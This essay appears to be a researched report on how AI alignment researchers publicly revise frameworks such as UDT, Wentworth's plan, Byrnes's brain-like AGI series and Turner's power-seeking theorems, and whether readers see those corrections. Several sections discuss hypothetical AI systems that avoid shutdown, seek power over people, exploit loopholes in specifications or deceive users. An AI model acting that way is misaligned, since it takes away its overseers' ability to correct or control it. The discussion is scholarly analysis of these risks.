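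Dai withdrew his confidence that UDT is the right approach, but he did not retract a theorem or say that one should refuse Omega. He wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had a definitive solution to any of these problems. He had mostly stopped working on decision theory and turned to metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how it makes progress. Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) takes up one of the difficulties, arguing that superintelligent agents would not automatically escape conflict by being updateless. An agent that ignores information is harder to exploit, but it also loses the benefits of using it.

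### Two ways of recording doubt

Dai's post is dated, and in it he gives his reasons and lists the difficulties one by one. He doesn't say which parts of UDT he would keep if the approach proved wrong. He published his doubts as a new post, so a link to the 2009 original doesn't lead directly to them.

Yudkowsky made his first correction to CEV in the paper itself, where he explained why he made it and what he kept, but readers still misreported it. His more important change of mind, that CEV is unsuitable for a first AI, is on a separate page, and MIRI's copy of the paper has no note about it. Someone who wants to work on UDT can start from Dai's list, while someone who wants to work on CEV has to read both of Yudkowsky's documents and work out where the later one differs.

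## Do yearly plans and change logs keep a framework up to date?

A yearly plan gives an author's current direction but doesn't update older posts. A change log can keep an old post accurate, as long as the author edits the post. John Wentworth and Steven Byrnes, two alignment researchers who publish on LessWrong, both revise their work more or less on a schedule. Wentworth has posted a version of his plan for solving alignment around the end of every year since 2021. Byrnes reviews his research at the end of most years and also edits the series of posts that sets out his framework.

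### Five versions of one plan

In *The Plan* (2021), Wentworth proposed to first clear up basic confusions about agents, such as whether a bacterium has goals or how to find out what goals a trained neural network has. He would then attempt ambitious value learning, building an AI that correctly learns human values and acts on them. He didn't think developers could succeed just by testing and adjusting existing systems, any more than they could reach the moon by improving the range of gliders. He expected AI with general abilities in perhaps 10 to 15 years, and gave his plan a better than even chance of working before then.

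Wentworth put abstraction first. People think about trees and cars rather than the particles that make them up, and an AI also has to use a simplified picture of the world. He suspects that many of these concepts are natural, meaning very different minds will arrive at them if they learn in the same environment. If he is right, and someone works out how to recognise these concepts, developers could look inside an AI and find its idea of a tree, or of what people want. He planned to study selection theorems next, which are mathematical results about the kinds of internal structure that training or evolution tends to produce.

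Wentworth hoped to make faster progress on agent foundations than MIRI had. He thought MIRI had mostly asked how to design an AI with certain guaranteed properties, whereas he wanted to understand agents in general, including bacteria and markets, which researchers can already observe.

| End of | What the AI should aim at | What Wentworth was working on | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Human values | Abstraction, then selection theorems | Better than 50% |
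| 2022 | Whichever good target the AI's own concepts can express | Abstraction, and getting the theory to work in practice | Slightly higher than in 2021 |
| 2023 | The same, by "retargeting the search" | Abstraction through natural latents, with singular learning theory in place of selection theorems | Not given |
| 2024 | The same | Testing natural latents on image generators | Below 50% |
| 2025 | The same | The next step after natural latents | Not given |

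### What Wentworth dropped and added

Wentworth gave up value learning as the immediate target in *The Plan* (2022). He had ignored corrigibility because he doubted it was a single concept and expected an AI with human values to accept correction anyway, since people want it to. But Wentworth understood Yudkowsky to argue in conversation that if human values include corrigibility, then giving an AI human values also requires solving the mathematical problems of corrigibility.

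Wentworth went back to MIRI's old results on corrigibility and found them unimpressive, a few quick ideas that had failed. He also found Yudkowsky's argument that corrigibility might have a simple core. An AI that knew it was prone to mistakes would want any AI it built to behave in certain ways, and corrigibility might consist of those behaviors. One reader considered this circular, because an AI that didn't find the concept natural wouldn't use it when building other AIs.

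Wentworth kept human values as his long-term aim and did not adopt corrigibility as his new target. He concluded that researchers would have to find out which targets an AI's own concepts can express. His daily work stayed the same because he picks problems that would block many different plans, and abstraction was still one of them. This keeps him from wasting effort when a plan changes, but it also means readers can learn little from a change of plan about whether the research is going well.

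In *The Plan* (2023), Wentworth made "retargeting the search" the centre of his proposal. Suppose a household robot plans by searching for actions that lead to clean rooms. Developers who understood its concepts would find where the network stores that goal and replace it with the robot's concept of what the owner wants. Wentworth liked such methods because they don't rely on rewards to shape the AI's aims. He acknowledged that this one depends on AI systems having a general search procedure with a replaceable goal.

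One reader argued that values are spread throughout a mind, so changing them precisely would be about as hard as writing a new mind, and asked how anybody could edit a person to care above all about proving the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics. Another answered that people can ask themselves what they would do if they had different goals, and that the resulting plans are not much worse than their usual ones. The first reader accepted that such an edit might work for ten minutes, but said that over fifty years alone on an island, the person would keep asking why they were working on the problem. The reader thought it would be hard to remove that question without damaging the curiosity needed to solve the problem.

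Wentworth also replaced selection theorems with singular learning theory in 2023. The theory relates what a network learns to how its error varies across its possible parameter settings. He thought it had the right picture of how training produces structure, though he wasn't yet convinced by all its measurements.

A commenter on the 2025 version objected that the basic theory describes a learner that considers every possible setting, whereas real training moves in steps between nearby settings. The commenter estimated that if a solution has 1,000 parts that are useless until all are in place, training needs roughly e^(1000c) steps to find it, for some constant c. If training can build the solution in pieces of at most 50 parts, each useful by itself, it needs roughly e^(50c) steps. If c is 0.1, the estimates are about 10⁴³ steps and about 150 steps. The commenter had not worked the argument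 out properly, but still considered the theory a useful first picture.

The main addition of 2023 was natural latents, a mathematical account of what makes a concept natural. In a box of gas, for example, a thermometer in either half shows about the same temperature. Once you know the temperature, you can learn almost nothing more about one half from the movements of the molecules in the other. Temperature is a natural latent of the gas because you can work it out from many separate parts and it captures everything those parts have in common. Wentworth's earlier mathematics needed infinite systems and a particular kind of model, and it handled approximation badly.

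### Forecasts and what became of them

Readers can compare what Wentworth expected with what happened, and he often does so himself. In 2021 he hoped to have efficient algorithms for finding abstractions in the first half of 2022. In 2022 he wrote that this "basically didn't happen". A test on the Game of Life, a simple simulated world, had failed, while a test on a small image network had gone quite well. He added that when theory runs ahead of practice, it may be losing touch with reality, though he wasn't too worried yet.

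He also reported that his largest practical test had failed. He and his collaborator David Lorell spent three to four months trying to build an image editor based on natural latents, and by the end of 2024 he called the project a major mistake because they had learned so little from it. In 2021 he had forecast that alignment would become a mature field, with agreed questions and tools, within about five years. In 2022 he thought this was happening faster than expected, but by 2024 he had largely given up hope of it, and his estimate of the chance of success fell below 50 per cent as a result.

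Other forecasts have had no follow-up. In 2022 Wentworth said he had privately expected the plan to take about eight years from 2021, including roughly three for the core concepts. Those three years ended in December 2024. A year later, in *The Plan*, Wentworth (2025) described his search for the next piece of theory as wide open and did not mention the estimate.

He explained there that researchers may be able to use natural latents to identify which quantities belong in a law, such as the energy and volume of a gas, but not to work out how the law connects them. He and Lorell were studying physical systems directly and also studying what different networks learn from them, an approach they understood less well.

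The estimate that has drawn the most criticism dates from 2024, when Wentworth and Lorell thought they needed to become three to four times as productive to feel roughly on track. If they had ten years, that meant 30 to 40 years of work at their pace at the time. Wentworth believed that working with Lorell had already made him about three times as productive, so another increase of that size seemed possible to him, especially if a working product gave them regular feedback.

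A reader of the 2025 version quoted this estimate and wrote that Wentworth did not seem to be making much progress relative to how close he thought he was. The reader thought Wentworth was generalizing too quickly from a few examples and should first study particular words and concepts in detail. Another commenter agreed and guessed that at least 10,000 earlier contributions had advanced the understanding of concepts as much as Wentworth and Lorell's work had. The first reader thought that figure was far too high and ranked Wentworth among the best alignment philosophers.

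Nobody seems to have answered the complaint about pace, and in the 2025 version Wentworth mentions neither the estimate nor the product that was supposed to provide feedback. The critic admitted they had not followed the research closely since the summer of 2024, and productivity in theoretical work is hard to measure. But Wentworth had made the estimate himself, and readers could have judged his progress much better if he had updated it.

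### Byrnes's yearly reviews

Byrnes works on the safety of brain-like AGI, AI that would learn the way the human brain does. He thinks that human intelligence comes mainly from one large learning algorithm centred on the cortex, that this algorithm is more powerful than today's language models, and that somebody will eventually copy or reinvent it. Such an AI would have a reward function, the equivalent of people's innate drives, such as hunger and the dislike of pain. Nobody knows what reward function would keep the AI from becoming indifferent to people.

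In *My AGI safety research* (2025), published that December, Byrnes expresses serious doubts about both of the solutions he has had in mind since at least 2022:

- Developers could give the AI particular desires, such as wanting to follow the law. Byrnes worries that the AI will keep learning, so that its concepts and options change and the desires no longer have the effect that the developers intended.
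- Developers could base the reward function on human social instincts, such as compassion. Byrnes fears that these instincts have good effects only in someone who thinks at human speed and lives in a human society where power is fairly balanced.

Byrnes writes that both of his proposals have severe problems, which may or may not be solvable, and that he has no better ideas. His goal for 2026 is the same as for 2025, to make progress on solving the problem or proving that no solution exists. A yearly review suits this sort of revision well. He has not found any particular sentence in an old post to be false, but anyone relying on his proposals would want to know how much less promising they now look to him.

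Readers can also compare what he did with the plan in his earlier review, *My AGI safety research* (2024). He expected to start 2025 with the bigger picture of AI safety and later return to the neuroscience of social instincts. He did both, but he says most of the year felt like wading through waist-deep mud because he was trying to apply the neuroscience to alignment. He finds neuroscience itself easier because there are plenty of experiments to draw on and an answer certainly exists.

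Byrnes did not write a review for 2023, and the top of the 2025 review links only to those of 2024 and 2022. As of 29 August 2026, Byrnes seems not to have published a newer one.

Wentworth and Byrnes used their yearly posts to report changes to their work, but they learned of their most important mistakes from other people. Wentworth changed his mind about corrigibility after talking to Yudkowsky. Byrnes credits a colleague, Seth Herd, with catching a critical mistake in a draft of two posts on social instincts, which Byrnes then completely rewrote.

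### Byrnes's change logs

Byrnes set out his framework in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, a series of fifteen posts first published in 2022, and has edited it several times since. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, probably from 2026, announced the latest large revision, about 18 months after the previous one. It lists the main changes, and he says there that the posts on the blog have more detailed change logs at the end.

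Byrnes rewrote his discussion of instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different goals to favour seeking power. He now says that it is not inevitable for every kind of motivation, but arises when an AI cares about the future state of the world, especially weeks or months ahead, because gaining options helps only if there is time to use them.

Byrnes argues against building AI without such preferences, because it would get little done and more careless companies would outcompete its developers. He thinks a powerful AI can have other preferences too. People have a mixture, and they still developed science and a global economy. He thinks brain-like AI could be similar, but nobody has worked out how.

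He has also added an eighth research programme, on the design of reward functions, to the seven he recommended in the final post. He gives it four stars out of five, or five when researchers aim it specifically at alignment. His reason is that researchers in reinforcement learning have always been more interested in how to maximise a reward than in what the reward should be.

Byrnes has also had to defend a claim he once took for granted. In early 2022 he saw no need to argue that an AI which optimises for a specification will exploit loopholes in it, because everyone in the field had seen this happen. Then chatbots learned to follow instructions sensibly, and many people concluded that the problem was solved. He kept the claim but added a section arguing that chatbots behave this way because they learn mainly by imitating people, and that this solution won't carry over to brain-like AI.

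Byrnes usually prints only the new text in the announcement. When he says he "rewrote" the discussion of instrumental convergence, for instance, readers can't tell from the announcement whether he changed his mind or only explained himself better.

Byrnes turned the series into a 200-page PDF for people who wanted to cite it but could not put forum posts in a bibliography. The detailed change logs are in the blog version, so someone who cites the PDF may not see them.

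### One early post by each author

Wentworth's 2021 post has not been maintained as carefully. A copy from August 2026 has no note at the top or beside the claims he has since dropped. It still gives the target as ambitious value learning and the odds as better than even. At the foot of the page, the site automatically lists about fifty posts and comments that link to it, including the 2022, 2023 and 2024 versions. The 2025 version is missing, though it is in the list below the 2023 version. A reader's review after the list warmly recommends the post and doesn't warn that some of its claims have been dropped.

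Readers who do find the 2023 version may not go back to the earlier ones. Wentworth tells them at the top not to worry if they haven't read those, because he will explain everything from the beginning, and in later years he has sent people to it for the full plan. But he doesn't repeat there why he stopped treating value learning as the immediate target, that the algorithms he had hoped for in 2022 never arrived, or what odds he once gave. A March 2026 copy of *What is John Wentworth's research agenda?*, an explainer for newcomers, still presents the old plan of ambitious value learning and selection theorems as his approach.

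The comparable case for Byrnes is the tenth post of his series, on the alignment problem, also from 2022. He added what he calls an important point to it in 2025, and his later revision added the section on chatbots and the new discussion of instrumental convergence. The post on the blog now gives his current view and ends with a log of changes. Turner instead left the text of his power-seeking post unchanged and put a warning above it.

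Updates to Byrnes's posts outside the series depend more on whether he gets round to them. In his 2025 review, he mentions an important correction to a 2024 post about how people come to like and admire others, but doesn't say what was wrong. He also writes that he isn't sure he stands by everything in one of his 2025 posts on how an AI's desires change as it learns. In a footnote, he says he has gone back and forth many times over whether to change a 2022 post about defending the world against out-of-control AI. Unless he adds a note to that post, people who read it without the review won't know he has doubts.

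## Do later readers and writers learn that a framework was revised?

A correction to a forum post reaches people who open the page afterwards, but writers who work from a conference paper, a summary or a recording can easily miss it, even if it is as prominent as Turner's.

### Who sees a correction on the forums

On LessWrong, an author who finds a mistake in an old post usually leaves the text in place and adds a line at the top that begins "Edit:" and links to something better. One user proposed hiding outdated posts instead, so that newcomers would not have to read through them. Others answered that many people already believe a popular post by the time it turns out to be wrong, and that if it disappeared, they would look for it, fail to find it and go on believing it. They preferred to keep the post and mark it as wrong, in the title if necessary.

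A note like this doesn't reach people who have already read the post and don't return. LessWrong's FAQ lists notifications for new posts, comments and private messages, but none for changes to an old post. Someone who learned the power-seeking theorems from Turner's post in 2020 would have had to reopen it after May 2023 to see his warning.

A new post reaches a different audience, mainly people who follow the author or read the front page. If the moderators select it as one of about three "curated" posts a week, they email it to a list that had over 30,000 subscribers in January 2025. Typically more than half of them open the email. Curation is the forum's only way of bringing a correction to thousands of people who weren't looking for it, but authors can't count on it, because the moderators choose posts for their quality and importance.

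When an author retracts a comment, the text stays on the page, struck through and marked as no longer endorsed. Posts have no equivalent. Retraction applies to the whole comment, so it doesn't suit an author who wants to withdraw only one of several claims. A correction in a new comment may be hard to find. One user complained below the FAQ that early comments collect votes and stay at the top, while few readers scroll down to see later ones.

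Below each post the site also lists other posts and comments that link to it. The list shows titles, dates and scores, but doesn't distinguish corrections from passing mentions. The list below the FAQ, for instance, includes more than twenty monthly welcome threads. A reader has to recognise a correction by its title, which is easy with *Serious Flaws in CAST* and much harder with the later versions of Wentworth's plan.

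The annual review gives authors an occasion to reassess their posts, but it normally covers each year's posts only once. The review of posts from 2021 began on 1 December 2022, when those posts were between 11 and 23 months old. On that schedule, Harms published his self-criticism a few weeks before his 2024 sequence came up for review, and Turner added his warning nearly two and a half years after his 2019 post came up. The paper on coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) and Dai's first post on updateless decision theory both predate the annual review.

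Wiki pages reach people who search for a concept rather than a particular post. Other people can correct a page if the originator has moved on, but they can also introduce mistakes, as happened with LessWrong's page on CEV. Moderators can edit posts too, but usually only to fix formatting or obvious slips. If an author doesn't mark a post as outdated, probably nobody else will.

### Copies that keep the old text

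A note on the original page doesn't change the copies. In his early post *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner offered a "closed-form solution to low impact" and wrote that he had come to believe the idea of impact had a simple core. The Nonlinear Library, a text-to-speech podcast, published a reading of the post. The text accompanying the recording opens with these claims and doesn't mention that Turner later gave up on the method.

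Turner explained both the impact penalty and the theorems in an AXRP interview in September 2021, nearly twenty months before he added his warning to the forum post. The interview is still a good introduction to the mathematics, and it accurately reflects what he thought at the time.

People also download posts in bulk. When a user asked about making a private archive, LessWrong's team said this was fine, that others had already made e-books of the site's posts, and that programs can fetch posts through the site's API. The user also wanted to fetch only what had changed since the last download, which the team said would be tricky. Without that feature, an archive keeps the old text of a revised post until somebody downloads it again.

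Published papers last longest and get the most academic citations. The conference's page for "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" still has the 2021 abstract, in which Turner and colleagues say that certain symmetries in an environment are enough for optimal policies to tend to seek power. Philosophers and computer scientists normally cite this version and have no particular reason to look for a forum post with nearly the same content.

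### The cases against the five checks

The table shows how the revisions in the earlier sections did on the five checks. "In part" means the author covered only some of what the check requires, and "unclear" means the state of the original page is not known.

| Revision | Seen from the original page | Claim named | Reason given | Says what survives | Dated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harms, formula for corrigibility | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
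| Harms, basin argument | From the overview only | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Turner, power-seeking theorems | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Turner, impact measures | No | In part | In part | Yes | Yes |
| Turner, shard theory | No | None withdrawn | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Christiano, amplification | In a comment | In part | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Barnes and Christiano, debate | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
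| MIRI, private research from 2017 | No | In part | In part | In part | Yes |
| MIRI, agent foundations team | Unclear | None withdrawn | Yes | In part | Yes |
| Yudkowsky, rules on agreement in CEV | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yudkowsky, CEV as a first AI's goal | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | One note only |
| Dai, updateless decision theory | No | In part | Yes | No | Yes |
| Wentworth, value learning as the target | In the list of links | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
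| Byrnes, series on brain-like AGI | Yes | In part | In part | Yes | Yes |

Only four of the fourteen revisions are visible on the page where a reader first sees the claim. Every author gave at least part of a reason for the revision, and nearly every record has a date. Most authors explained their revisions reasonably well, but in places where a newcomer wouldn't think to look.

### Thorstad's critique of the power-seeking theorems

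The power-seeking theorems are a good test of whether a visible warning is enough, because Turner's warning passes all five checks and outsiders still discuss the theorems. The philosopher David Thorstad has criticised them twice since Turner added the warning. Thorstad (2024), *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, raised five objections to them and to an older theorem by MIRI researchers. Thorstad (2026), *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, reduced these to three and directed them at the 2021 paper.

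His target is a well-known argument that AI could destroy humanity's future, in a version by Joe Carlsmith. Roughly, Carlsmith expects that people will be able to build powerful AI agents and have strong incentives to do so, that safe ones will be much harder to make than ones that merely look attractive, that some of the unsafe ones will seek power over people, and that this will grow until humanity permanently loses control. Many people support the step about seeking power by saying that power helps with almost any goal. Thorstad separates three claims that this remark can blur together:

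- Goal Realization. Some things, such as money or power, make success more likely for a wide range of goals.
- Goal Pursuit. A wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. They will pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Goal Realization is therefore true of him and money, but the catastrophic version of the claim is false. Carlsmith's argument needs the catastrophic version, and his critics can easily accept Goal Realization.

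Thorstad's first objection is that Turner's team proved results about avoiding shutdown, which don't show that an AI would try to take control. The results would matter if an AI were already trying, because people could not then rely on switching it off. He adds that the team defines power as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, so even a household robot that wants only to help its owner does better with more options. The team did conjecture that agents would gather resources at the expense of others, but Thorstad finds little argument for this in the paper. He cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that an agent might even lose options by disempowering people, since it would have fewer others to deal with.

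The second objection is that engineers could easily remove the danger the theorems describe. Thorstad replaces the single off state with a closed network of states he calls Dreamland. An agent can move around in Dreamland but never leave, and every state there represents a harmless activity, such as counting sheep.

The robot in the earlier example could be switched off or park for good in one of three places, and being switched off was best under a quarter of the possible reward assignments. Suppose it now has four ways of being off instead of one. The highest reward is equally likely to fall on any of the seven final states, so being off is best under four-sevenths of the assignments, or 57 per cent. With thirty ways of being off, the figure would be 30 out of 33, or 91 per cent.

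Thorstad thinks defenders of the theorems have to choose between two bad replies. They can accept that most agents would go to sleep, which makes the problem easy to fix. Or they can say that a clever agent would notice how similar all the ways of sleeping are and value them similarly, but then they can no longer argue from the number of states, as the original result does. The real world offers far more outcomes than three parking places, but harmless states are also easy to add. Twenty on-off switches in the robot's memory have 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible settings. The objection seems sound against anyone who treats the count as a forecast, but the theorem still gives the right majority for each version of the environment.

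Thorstad's third objection is that the shuffled reward functions matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with them. Suppose a robot gives the highest value to being off. Swapping its values around would produce three robots that prefer to stay on, but this robot acts on the values it has. Thorstad compares this to a man who meets an old lady at a crossing and would much rather help her than rob her. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, most ways of shuffling his values would make him a criminal, but this doesn't make it any likelier that he would have become one. Likewise, developers who train an AI reasonably well, if imperfectly, are not choosing its values at random.

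This is a strong objection to the theorems as evidence about trained systems. Thorstad also suggests that a superintelligent system would reliably conclude that switching itself off is better than disempowering humanity, but that is a prediction about how training will turn out, and it needs its own evidence. In the 2024 paper, he wrote that existing systems can already reproduce many human moral judgements, but that someone could still argue that an advanced system would understand morality without being moved by it. In the later paper, he asked the language model GPT-4o whether, if told to cure cancer quickly, it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, and it refused. The refusal is evidence that the model understands the problem, but weaker evidence of what a more capable agent would do.

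The 2024 list also included the "wise fool" problem. Thorstad argued that people who worry about AI imagine systems clever enough to overpower humanity but model them as simple learners that cannot weigh reasons against doing so. He warned against assuming that a system trained with rewards learns only the best policy for collecting them, because what the trained system pursues can differ from what training rewards.

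### What Thorstad left out

Turner makes the same distinction in a warning at the top of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, where he explains why he no longer considers the theorems relevant. He added the warning three years before Thorstad's later paper, which does not mention or cite it or Turner's 2022 essay on reward. Thorstad cites the 2021 conference version, which came out before Turner had made his argument, and lists it among the academic papers that defend concerns about existential risk. He also quotes its statement that agents maximising average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them.

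Thorstad was entitled to criticize a published paper, and most of his objections would stand even if he had known about the warning. But his readers will probably come away thinking that Turner still defends the argument. Thorstad also doesn't discuss the most interesting question left between them, which is whether the theorems are informative about a system that has come to plan towards goals of its own. Turner still thinks they are, though Thorstad's third objection applies there as well, since shuffling doesn't show which goals a system will have.

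One of Thorstad's references suggests that an outsider may know this literature only loosely. He lists "Turner and Schneider 2020" among the theorems that build on the 2021 paper. According to his bibliography, this is an essay by Cody Turner and Susan Schneider about merging with AI and radical brain enhancement, so he seems to have included it by mistake.

### Two summaries for newcomers

AISafety.info, also known as Stampy, is a website that answers newcomers' questions about AI safety. In August 2023, three months after Turner's warning, markov (2023) announced sixteen new answers in the LessWrong post *Stampy's AI Safety Info*. One was *What are the power-seeking theorems?*, by Jannes Elstner. A team member said the site had about 20,000 visitors a month.

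In the comments, CarolusRenniusVitellius argued that the theorems are weaker than a first reading suggests, because they describe an agent picked at random from a large collection, whereas developers choose rewards to get the behaviour they want. The commenter gave the example of a game that can last up to a million steps, with a reward for quitting at one particular step. If someone chose that step at random, 999,564 of the million possibilities would lead an optimal player to continue past step 436. But a developer who wants the player to stop at step 436 can reward it for stopping there. The commenter also said that adding a few atoms to a room vastly increases the number of its possible states, and that nobody would expect an agent to prefer the room with more atoms for that reason.

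Elstner agreed that the theorems, at least in Turner's own work, show only what happens across a collection of agents. He pointed to a 2023 paper by Krakovna and Kramar, *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, as an improvement because it doesn't rely on picking reward functions at random. The user replied that its proof still seemed to depend on the number of final states, so the argument would be a thousand times weaker with a thousand times as many states.

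Elstner invited the user to suggest changes in the document behind the answer. The user ended the exchange by offering to add a concise caveat there, and mentioned Turner's remarks on the same problem, which the user said Elstner had noted, so both seem to have known that Turner had doubts. In a copy of the answer from October 2025, the caveat is general. Elstner writes that the theorems apply only to reinforcement learning agents, depend on many simplifying assumptions and "do not prove our certain doom". He also writes that they predict more power-seeking as agents become more advanced. The copy doesn't mention Turner's argument that reward is not what a trained system pursues, and it is unclear whether the user ever added anything.

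Below the same announcement, Thomas Kwa, who had worked at MIRI, pointed out that the answer about Christiano's centre, ARC, left out the approach ARC had spent roughly the past year on. A team member made a note and promised an update. When specialists point out problems with a summary, its maintainers do respond, but a general reader can't tell which answers specialists have reviewed.

In this small group of texts, only the unsigned report *Power-Seeking AI* mentions Turner's doubts. It says that Turner has "expressed reservations about over-interpreting these theoretical results" because optimal policies differ from the policies that training produces, but it omits his stronger point about reward. In the next sentence, it claims that the gap between theory and practice narrowed dramatically in 2024 and 2025, as evidence from deployed systems began to validate the predictions. This gives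 the theorems too much credit. If a trained system resists shutdown, people have good reason to worry, but the theorems didn't predict it, because they don't describe how trained systems choose.

### CAST and CEV

There is less to check for CAST, because the main paper that uses the framework, by Potham and Harms, came out before the correction. The two people who reviewed the sequence on LessWrong after the correction both discussed the flaws, but Harms had already put his warning on the page, so they were the readers most likely to know about them.

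People did notice the correction in Yudkowsky's paper on CEV, but several writers misread it as a judgment on the whole idea. When a forum user repeated this misreading, others objected and the user withdrew it, but the same error stayed on the wiki for years.

This sample is small and not random. For the theorems, it includes only three texts from after Turner's warning, one of which mentions his doubts, and that is too few for a meaningful percentage. Silence is also hard to interpret, since a writer may know about a disclaimer and think it irrelevant. The texts do show that an academic paper can omit a clear, dated warning added to the original forum post three years earlier.

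### How science at large compares

Researchers in other fields rarely announce that they have stopped believing their own results. Rohrer, Tierney, Uhlmann and colleagues (2021) reported on their Loss-of-Confidence Project in *Putting the Self in Self-Correction*. They invited psychologists to write publicly about a finding of their own that they no longer trusted because of a problem they took responsibility for, and published 13 such statements. They also surveyed 316 researchers from several disciplines, 44 per cent of whom said they had lost confidence in at least one of their published findings, though few had said so publicly. The respondents volunteered, so the true proportion may well be lower.

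The forum authors look open by this standard, but the comparison is biased in their favor. The table above includes only authors who wrote about their doubts, so it misses anyone who quietly stopped believing in a framework. Editing a blog post is also much easier than correcting a journal article.

Two studies found that biomedical authors who cite a retracted paper rarely mention the retraction. In *Phenomena of Retraction*, Budd, Sievert and Schultz (1998) examined 299 later citations of retracted articles and found that only 19, or 6.4 per cent, mentioned it. In *Continued use of retracted papers*, Hsiao and Schneider (2021) examined 13,252 passages that cited a paper after its retraction and found that only 722, or 5.4 per cent, acknowledged it.

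Papers also rarely mention that a study they cite has failed to replicate. In *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) examined studies from psychology, economics and general science journals that three large projects had tried to replicate. After a failure became public, only 12 per cent of citations of the original study acknowledged it. In *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?*, von Hippel (2022) followed 98 psychology articles from 2008 that other researchers had tried to replicate. Compared with a success, a failure reduced later citations by only 5 to 9 per cent, which could have been chance. Fewer than 3 per cent of the articles that cited an original also cited the attempt to replicate it.

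Turner's case is milder than a retraction. A retracted article may contain invented data, and nobody should build on it, but Turner's theorems are still true and writers may properly cite them for what they prove. The comparison is closest for Harms's formula, which is wrong, and it suggests that writers who rely on the formula will often not mention its failure unless they follow the citation back to the page with the warning.

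### Does the work add up?

People on the forum also disagree about whether alignment research accumulates at all. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, which he described as a postmortem, Wentworth (2024) compared most researchers to somebody who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because that is where the light is. He argued that they choose problems on which they can make visible progress with existing systems. In his account, their results attract money and newcomers, while people who look at the central difficulties see no way to start and turn to something easier, so the field grows without getting closer to a solution. He wanted to recruit people with training like a physicist's because, in his experience, they often see where to start.

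One commenter, who described themselves as an outsider, thought theorists were in a worse position than the people Wentworth criticised. The commenter argued that physicists can usually test a theory, and that where they can't, as with string theory, they still dispute whether the work deserves funding. They added that for every mathematical model that captures a complicated problem, very many similar ones miss it, and only testing against real systems can tell them apart. Another reader doubted that a careful theorist would be left with so many possible models, but agreed that people find it hard to make progress without concrete feedback.

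A third commenter defended Wentworth's kind of theory as preparation for experiments. Researchers testing whether a model deceives its users might find activity inside the network that is connected with deception, but this activity may only represent someone else's lies. To tell the difference, they need to know what deception by the model itself would look like, which is a conceptual question whichever systems they study. This is a fair reply, though it supports working on such concepts in general more than it supports any particular theory of them.

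New evidence doesn't necessarily bring the two sides together. Rohin Shah had argued that trained networks would mostly rely on rules of thumb, because searching through possible plans takes too much computation. If so, developers may not find a search procedure whose goal they could replace, as Wentworth hopes to do. One reader thought that OpenAI's o-series models, which answer better when they spend more computation on a question, had made this argument look ironic. Shah stood by it, replying that a system can benefit from thinking longer without containing an explicit goal that anyone could find and replace. The reader said that Wentworth meant a more efficient kind of search than the one Shah had said took too much computation. Neither had to give up much, because they hadn't agreed in advance on what observation would count against either position.

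Among the frameworks, debate has the clearest record of researchers building on earlier work. Barnes and Christiano described an obstacle, and other researchers designed a method to get around it. Harms's case suggests that theorists can get feedback without experiments, since a calculation exposed his error, but finding it took seventeen months because hardly anyone had looked.

Technical work on the power-seeking theorems has built on earlier results. Turner and Tadepalli relaxed the assumption that agents are optimal, and Krakovna and Kramar then dropped the random choice of rewards. Objections to the theorems, however, have been repeated. Richard Ngo told Turner in the comments on the original theorems that developers don't choose rewards at random. CarolusRenniusVitellius made the same point below the AISafety.info announcement in 2023 and added that extra states shouldn't affect what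 an agent prefers. Thorstad later developed both points at length for philosophers without citing either discussion.
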